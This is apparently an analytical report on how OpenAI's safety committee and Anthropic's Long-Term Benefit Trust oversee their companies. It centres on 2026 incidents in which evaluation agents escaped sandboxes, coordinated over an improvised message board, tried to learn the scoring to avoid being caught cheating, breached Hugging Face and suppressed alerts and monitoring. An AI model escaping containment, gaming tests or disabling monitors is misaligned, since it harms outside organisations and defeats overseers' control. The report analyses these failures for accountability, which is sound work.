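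Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later, he and others signed Not For Private Gain's report on the committee's apparent lack of staff. A shortage of money can hardly be the reason, since the foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion on paper and it had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. The foundation can also ask the company for staff at no cost.

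A lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research. Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer does not prove that nobody at the foundation works on oversight. But his description is odd, because the foundation's committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

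Staff would matter most at the second step of the five-step test, where a committee has to understand what it is told. If managers tell the committee that a model passed its containment tests, a full-time analyst could read the test logs and ask the engineers which attacks they had left out. A member with a day job and a few hours to prepare will probably have to rely on the managers' summary. Kolter has the expertise to ask good questions, but no one person can check every claim about every major model at a company of OpenAI's size.

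All the committee's members except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board, if the rest of the membership is the same as in 2025. This gives them direct access to the company's information, but they have to be loyal to the company as its directors and may have to obstruct it as committee members. The 2025 agreements require directors on both boards to have yearly training on their separate duties, which is a modest remedy.

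Not For Private Gain counted six of the foundation's ten directors in early September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer, and he is the only one of the six known to have served on the committee after Altman and Taylor left it. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so although a commercial tie is a reason for concern, it doesn't reliably predict how a director will act.

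The committee has no known staff of its own, so it depends on the company's safety teams. One of these, the preparedness team, assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

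The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin concluded that no single team could now see all of the risks. This would make the committee's job harder, because a model's dangers can combine across subjects and someone has to put the findings together. Jain could do that if those senior staff all report to her, but the committee would then depend heavily on how well she summarised the work of several teams.

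### Paul Christiano's appointment

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He did early work on training models with human feedback and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When he joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, he was an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models.

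The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal applies to his work as a government adviser, so he cannot evaluate models for the government while he helps to oversee a developer. The Foundation mentioned no limit on his work for the committee in the announcement.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He said these figures were meant to communicate his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

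Christiano gave two main reasons. The first was that AI systems might soon be able to do AI research without human help, and each improvement would then speed up the next. He thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. The second was that developers train agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He believed recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical danger. If both happened together, people might have very little time to correct a model that had started to resist them.

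Given these views, Christiano is unlikely to treat a launch review as a formality. He also has the technical background to question a safety case in detail, which Kolter had previously been best placed to do. But Christiano has only one vote, and he can give the committee only part of his time because of his other work. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because its proceedings are confidential and most of what is known about its results comes from a few sentences of Kolter's testimony.

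### The three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 8 the three published a letter, which they addressed to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because those bodies held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

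Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside assessor METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that a manager told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months raising concerns about the company's ability to monitor its models.

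Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, and called the dismissals "pretextual", as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three explained that Wang, by contrast, had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She later asked for the access to be removed, but the technical staff failed to remove it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also denied that any of them had leaked information to a news site about new kinds of model that would be harder to monitor.

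The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Monitoring partly means reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Korbak had investigated why such monitoring had become less reliable in models of Astra's class. An oversight committee ought to hear about known problems of this kind early.

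OpenAI replied the next day. Its research leaders said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not say what the three had done. OpenAI agreed with the letter that developers across the industry needed to preserve their ability to monitor models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In November it signed agreements with METR and three others, so the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to drop METR has not come true.

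Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Companies have good reasons to protect confidential information, and they often keep the details of dismissals private to protect the employees. But OpenAI is asking the public to trust an investigation that it carried out itself and has not published. The researchers' account is much more detailed, though they chose what to include.

Some of the damage to the committee's sources of information would occur even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. The committee learns about problems mainly from managers' briefings, information that reaches the board, and contact with safety staff. Of these sources, staff are the most likely to report something that managers would prefer to leave out. If they see three colleagues lose their jobs and don't know which rule the three broke, it is safest for them to say less. The letter described such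 an effect among former colleagues, but its only evidence was the researchers' own impression.

Balesni also said in the letter that he had discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives before the dismissals, and that he understood senior people at OpenAI supported it. If his account is accurate, at least some directors had heard about the problem from someone who worked on it. He did not name these directors or say whether any served on the committee.

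OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly to the letter, and there is no public sign of a separate reply from the committee. The committee had its own reason to look into the dismissals, because two of the three dismissed employees had worked on the Hugging Face investigation that it was supposed to oversee. It could have asked to see the findings against them and told the remaining staff, without revealing private details, whether it was satisfied that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns.

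## The Hugging Face breach and the warnings that preceded it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It thought it had cut the agents in the test off from the internet, but they found a way out. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its service for customers. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour as early as May. They investigated it in June and let the testing continue, then investigated again in early July and restarted the testing two days later. Staff therefore knew of a problem weeks before the attack, which raises the question of whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee.

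Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs events from the company's own records. For the other account, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. Under the agreed terms, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers only June 26 to July 13 and leaves out OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. METR is therefore a fairly independent source on what the agents did, but the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI to learn who at the company knew about it.

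### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to break in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

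Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a server meant only to supply them with software packages.

METR estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, because they expected an automated scorer to read their records and catch them cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. METR's figures are approximate because the records were so long that it had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6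 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face, took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

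### What OpenAI knew and when

The table is based on the reports by OpenAI and METR. Its last column covers only what is public, so someone may have told the committee even where the entry is "none".

| What happened | Who saw it | What they decided | Any sign that the committee knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26: an agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI does not identify | Not public | None |
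| June 27: a security tool flags suspicious traffic in the research network | On-call responders, who trace it to ExploitGym agents and the message board | To advise that stopping the evaluation "was not required" | None |
| July 4–5: heavy agent activity crashes the package server | Incident responders, who find that agents had taken administrator control | To take the server offline, revoke credentials and build a replacement | None |
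| July 7: the replacement server is running | Whoever approved the restart, whom neither report names | To resume cyber evaluations | None |
| July 8–13: agents regain internet access, start a new message board and attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but apparently nobody at OpenAI | Hugging Face cuts the agents off on July 13 | None |
| July 16–17: Hugging Face discloses a security incident | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | To ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data | None |
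| July 19–20: a security tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Incident responders, who find a link to Hugging Face | To stop the evaluation and inform Hugging Face | None, though teams reported to "executive leadership" |
| July 21: OpenAI discloses its agents' role | The public | To investigate, with outside help | OpenAI has said that the committee oversees the investigation, but not when it first heard of the breach |

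The earliest message that OpenAI later found on the board dates from May 12, when an agent asked others for a file it was missing. About two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the board. It is unclear whether the team recorded what it saw or told anyone, so this may not count as a known problem.

Nobody shut the board down, and that probably made the agents' behaviour worse. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, even when it cheats. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents could use the board and reach the internet. In a review after the breach, OpenAI found that the model had probed the surrounding computer systems increasingly often over part of one training run. The review also found that agents had started to share more serious kinds of information with each other. There is no sign that anyone was tracking the trend at the time.

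### The decisions of June 27 and July 7

By June 27 the problem was known. The security tool had flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test. They found that the agents were using the package server to leave messages for each other and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised against stopping the test.

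The responders' advice is easier to understand given that an alarm during a hacking test can look like a sign that the test is working. They also did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before. But each agent was supposed to work alone, and sharing findings was not part of the test. A researcher who understood the models might have seen why sharing mattered more than the port sweep.

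OpenAI does not explain who received the advice or who had the final say. As part of its fixes, it promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work and approving its restart, which suggests that those rights had not been clear enough.

The response to the server crash was more forceful. Responders discovered the takeover on July 5. Within about a day they had taken the server offline, replaced it, blocked the flaw that the agents had used, and reported it to JFrog, which makes the server software. They treated the crash as a security flaw and handled that part of the problem well.

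OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But responders had identified the message board on June 27. If both statements are true, the finding did not reach the responders' own leaders in the week before the crash, and the communication failure occurred among the people who handle incidents, several steps below any board committee.

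On July 7, OpenAI approved the restart and its researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents. Agents had regained internet access by just after midnight UTC, about three hours after the first runs in METR's data began. The repair had closed one route to the internet, but the impossible tasks still gave agents a reason to look for another. OpenAI describes the repairs in detail but does not say that it tested, before the restart, whether agents could still contact each other.

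Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the attack as it happened. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

It isn't clear that OpenAI did anything to end the attack. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the rest. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but it could not establish which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

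OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident on July 17, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, around noon UTC, a security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of its machines.

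OpenAI took even longer to shut everything down. By July 23 its staff had reported that all work with this family of research models had stopped, but on July 29 they found another version of the model still in use and shut it down. OpenAI now says it is building tools that can halt a whole type of evaluation at once.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Not For Private Gain thought OpenAI's own disclosures "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable".

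OpenAI could certainly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by keeping the evaluation switched off, because the agents that carried it out came from the runs that started on July 7.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on another company. In late May, agents doing unrelated work had found other people's access tokens for Hugging Face and used them to create a repository there. Anyone who knew about both this and the administrator takeover would have had good reason to worry about harm outside OpenAI. But OpenAI does not say when it learned of the May activity, and it may have found out only after the breach. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This suggests that some staff saw a pattern, but not that those who approved the restart did.

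Critics also disagree with OpenAI about the cause. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The restart after two days is equally consistent with that view and with engineers believing they had fixed the problem. Neither August report contains evidence about the motives of whoever approved the restart.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims against both. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something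 that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

No court has ruled on these allegations. In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that the agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight.

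Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued. The 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. The complaint mentions incidents involving RubyGems (a public library of software packages), the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data from the Australian sites in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach.

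If the numbers are right, OpenAI disclosed roughly three times as many incidents to investigators as to the public. That is a serious gap in disclosure, but weaker evidence that OpenAI ignored known problems. After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of earlier runs for misbehaviour, so it may have discovered many of the 80 incidents long after they happened. A list of when staff first learned of each incident would help settle this, and the committee could compare it with its own briefings.

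The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, restore money or property acquired through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Bonta also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but the orders about testing and profits are likely to matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

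OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents, so he is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But his response does not explain why OpenAI restarted the evaluation on July 7.

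Fifteen other states formed a coalition to demand transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI used the experimental model only internally, although Pennsylvania's announcement describes it as "released".

### The incident of September 20

In its August report, OpenAI had promised to respond much faster. When its monitoring software detects something worrying, it is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts go to people on call day and night. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded.

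Less than four weeks later, on September 20, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and used a chatbot outside the company. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

If this is accurate, OpenAI had become far better at detecting escapes. Its agents had reached the internet for weeks in May and June, and OpenAI discovered the July breach only after an announcement by the victim and a later alert. But this run continued for two hours after detection, well outside the limits OpenAI had just set itself, if the alert was serious enough for those limits to apply. It is not known who received the alert or what they did during those two hours.

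Agents can do a lot of damage in that time, as the events of July 19 had shown. OpenAI could have avoided the delay with a rule that ended any run as soon as an agent crossed a network boundary. It would also end some runs over false alarms, and restarting a large training run can be expensive. Managers may reasonably want a person to look first, but then that person has to be available and allowed to stop the run without approval.

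OpenAI had earlier paused some of its training and testing as GPT-6 Astra approached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, according to Not For Private Gain, and it restarted its largest training run only on August 28. The pause showed that the company was willing to stop valuable work, but managers could plan it in advance, so it does not show that staff can end a run within minutes of an alert.

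Detection may also be less reliable than the September case suggests, and a plan that starts with an alert fails if an agent can prevent that alert. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, a report Bonta cited in the complaint, according to the Associated Press.

### What is known about the committee

OpenAI mentions the Safety and Security Committee only once in its technical report, near the end. It says that the investigation and repairs have gone through its "established safety governance processes" and that the committee provides independent oversight at board level. It does not say when anyone told the committee about the message board, the server crash or the attack. Not For Private Gain did not know, and asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed and what the committee had done in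 response.

The public record therefore does not show whether the committee met the first step of the five-step test, learning of the problem, for any of the warnings before the breach. Someone may have told Kolter about the June alert or the July crash in a confidential briefing. But the leaders who handled incidents apparently did not know about the message board in early July, so a committee briefed by managers probably did not either.

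On the second step, there is no evidence of what the committee understood. It would probably have needed help, since the on-call staff had the technical details on June 27 and still did not think the test needed to stop. If they had sent the committee a one-line summary such as "Unusual traffic during a cyber evaluation, investigated, no further action needed," it would have been an honest account of what they believed, and few part-time directors would have questioned it.

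The committee may not have had the power to act. The warnings came from training and testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack, so the committee had no launch to review or delay. It might have been able to use its broader approval right, but the exact terms of that right are secret.

There is no public sign that the committee took the fourth step, using any of its powers. It isn't known to have had a say in the decisions to continue on June 27 or restart on July 7. OpenAI attributes the shutdowns after July 19 to its own responders. The committee's members aren't at fault for this if nobody had told them about the warnings.

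The committee can most fairly be judged on the final step, checking that the problem is fixed, because by late August it knew about the breach and was supposed to be overseeing the investigation. Members could have asked for a simple drill in which engineers trigger a serious alert in a harmless run and time how long the run takes to stop. A drill before September 20 might have exposed the two-hour delay. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee asked for one. Under OpenAI's published plan for future incidents, security, safety and research staff would receive alerts, but the plan does not mention telling the committee.

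## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board and can act on a particular model only through those directors. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold a model back.

### Class T stock and the board

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, at the close of a funding round, and amended its corporate charter to add a new class of stock, Class T, that only the Trust could hold. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, Class T gives its holder no claim on profits and no vote on most stockholder questions. Its one important right is to elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board.

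The Trust could at first elect only a minority of Anthropic's directors, and the number grew in stages, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained. The stages depended partly on dates and partly on how much money Anthropic raised, and the Trust was due to reach a majority by 2027. By October 2026, it had the right to fill four of the seven board seats.

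The table combines the S-1 with *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an account of the company's charter by a pseudonymous writer called loops.

| Seats | Directors on October 7, 2026 | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them after the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust | The Trust |
| Two | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | Voting stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the co-founders' hands |
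| One | Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred stock | Voting stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the co-founders' hands |

Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in Trump's White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan, but its announcement about Liddell did not mention the Trust; loops worked out by elimination that the Trust must have chosen him.

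The vacancy dates from May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. Five months later the trustees had still not replaced him, and loops thought they "should really get on filling that vacant seat". With six directors left, the Trust's choices had only half the votes. The company's charter lets the chief executive break ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so for at least five months Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly between the Trust's directors and the rest.

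### The trustees and what they hear

The Trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, is the chair. Anthropic has also announced the appointments of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Because the terms are short, someone named in an old announcement may no longer be a trustee.

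These are experienced people, but none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looked like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". This could matter at the second step of the five-step test, understanding the problem. Trustees who have run large institutions may be very good at noticing that a chief executive is hiding something but still not know how to interpret a test log.

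Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they cannot be paid in shares, but they could be paid a fee. The size of that fee and who sets it would also affect their independence.

Anthropic has to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as, according to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to object. But a model defect is not a transfer, so the trustees would probably have to hear about most defects from directors or managers. They presumably have such conversations, since Anthropic says that the Trust advises the board and the company's leaders on the risks of AI.

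### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic has long acknowledged that stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent if enough of them agree. It calls the provisions that allow this a "failsafe". One argument for a failsafe is that trustees choose their own successors, so without one nobody could correct a Trust that had gone badly wrong.

Critics replied that the failsafe might leave the Trust with no real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If stockholders could abolish the Trust as soon as it cost them money, trustees would have little reason to oppose them.

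In 2024 a blogger obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Changing the clauses about the Trust required a set level of stockholder support and the votes of 75% of the board. On a board of seven, two directors could have blocked a change. The blogger considered this mildly good news but thought the earlier concerns all still applied in some form.

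Anthropic has since rewritten the charter, and loops found no clause in the September 2026 version that let stockholders override the Trust. Stockholders could convert Class T stock into ordinary shares only if the Trust consented. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The Trust also appears to have signed a voting agreement, which was not public in early October either, and loops thought it might bind the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. There is no evidence that it does, but if it did, someone else would hold part of the trustees' main power, which is a strong reason to publish the agreement. loops expected that the stock market listing might make both documents public.

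After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the co-founders could overrule the Trust if the employees joined them. The seven co-founders now control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. They hold it through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote and the majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four co-founders can therefore cast the whole 50.1%. Other employees receive Class E stock, which carries a vote on "certain limited matters", presumably including overruling the Trust.

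If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the Trust has moved from investors to insiders. Early critics feared that investors would scrap the Trust to protect their returns, which is now much less likely. But the founders run the company that the Trust is supposed to watch, and many of its employees own shares. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees sided with their chief executive against the board within days. If Anthropic's employees similarly sided with management against the Trust, their votes could help abolish it.

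Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the structure, so its reply to critics is mainly what it wrote in the filing. The company described the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also planned for a future without Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The founders' long commitment to safety is a reasonable argument for letting them run the company, but a weaker one for letting them remove the body that oversees them.

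### From a trustee's concern to a halted release

Suppose a trustee hears, a week before launch, that a new Claude model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. If the managers share her concern, one phone call may be enough to stop the launch. If they want to launch anyway, stopping them would require five things to happen.

1. She persuades enough of the other trustees. How many she needs depends on the trust agreement.
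2. The trustees persuade the directors they elected. Directors owe their duty to the company and not to the Trust, so they are free to disagree.
3. Those directors win a vote of the board. If the other three want to launch, all four of the Trust's directors have to vote together, and all four seats have to be filled.
4. The board tells the chief executive to hold the model back, although it is unclear whether the company must defer to the board on a release.
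5. The chief executive complies, and staff stop the launch.

The process takes longer if anyone refuses. The trustees can remove directors who will not act, but finding replacements can be slow, as it was with Kreps's seat. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so they would need a board willing to do it. Even when OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, he returned five days later. Customers would have been using the model for months by the time the trustees had completed these steps.

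The Trust is better suited to slow problems, such as a chief executive who repeatedly keeps things from the board, or a board that accepts every deadline managers set. A board has authority over the whole business, so the Trust's directors could also object to a training run or to how employees use a model. This is an advantage over OpenAI's committee, whose clearest power is over releases.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If they see test results before a launch, they could raise a concern with the board without going through the Trust. The trustees, not the founders, appointed both members, which makes them more independent. But Narasimhan also runs a large drug company, which may limit his time for the committee, and the committee probably has no more authority over a release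 than the full board.

### The rewritten safety policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

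The argument for the change is that if Anthropic pauses and its rivals do not, less careful developers move ahead and the world is no safer. The argument against it is that the pledge mattered most in a close race, because a developer with a long lead can pause without losing much and hardly needs to promise to do so.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. If Anthropic followed this rule for the new policy, the trustees heard about it beforehand and the directors they had elected could vote on it. That would have met the first two steps of the five-step test, putting the Trust in a much better position than OpenAI's committee seems to have been in before the Hugging Face breach.

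But being consulted does not give the trustees a veto, and it is unclear what they advised. The Trust does not have to file anything publicly, as loops notes, so the lack of visible protest is not evidence that the trustees agreed or that they did nothing.

The new policy made it harder for the Trust's directors to insist on a pause, whatever they thought of the change. The old pledge was a stopping rule, a condition agreed in advance under which work is halted or reviewed. A director who wanted to stop could cite it and ask whether the safeguards were adequate. Now a director also has to win an argument about how far ahead Anthropic is, and managers know far more about that than any part-time director does.

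On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The new promise resembles the old pledge but contains no test that a director could hold the company to. It also fits poorly with the S-1, which Mowshowitz took to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded assessors on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

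### The breaches disclosed in July

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

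The trustees knew about the breaches by July 30 at the latest, because the breaches were public by then. It is unclear whether anyone told them earlier. The notice duties that loops describes do not clearly cover a test that goes wrong, so this kind of problem could fail to reach the Trust, just as the June alert at OpenAI seems not to have reached its committee. If Anthropic's staff noticed the first breach in April, the trustees may have gone three months without hearing of a known problem, but if staff discovered all three breaches in July, they had nothing to report before then.

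The pauses are good evidence that someone at Anthropic could stop valuable work, but they show little about the Trust because it is unclear whether managers or the board ordered them. It is similarly unclear whether managers or the board made OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Kreps's seat was empty throughout. If the other directors were the same as in October, the Trust's three directors could not have outvoted the chief executive on whether to pause training or when to restart it. There is no sign that they wanted to, but the trustees could have removed this weakness at any time by electing a fourth director, and a serious incident gave them good reason to do so quickly.

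### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that public investors cannot outvote the Trust or the founders. Public investors have at most 49.9% of the votes on general matters and no say over the Trust's four directors. The founders can now decide who fills the other three seats, including the one that preferred stockholders used to control, so a hostile buyer could own most of the company's shares without being able to choose any directors.

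These protections will partly outlast the founders. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

The listing has also given a manager a formal role in choosing directors. Because the Trust, an independent body, elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Her influence on the four seats the trustees fill may be small, since they elect those directors themselves.

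According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned in the filing that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from investors' own, and that the company's public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. An investor who loses money because Anthropic delays a model will find it hard to claim that the company hid this risk.

Investors and suppliers can put pressure on a company even without votes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. It had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so holding back one model for a few weeks would not endanger the company. A year-long pause might, because Anthropic would have to pay most of the remaining $825 billion from future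 sales.

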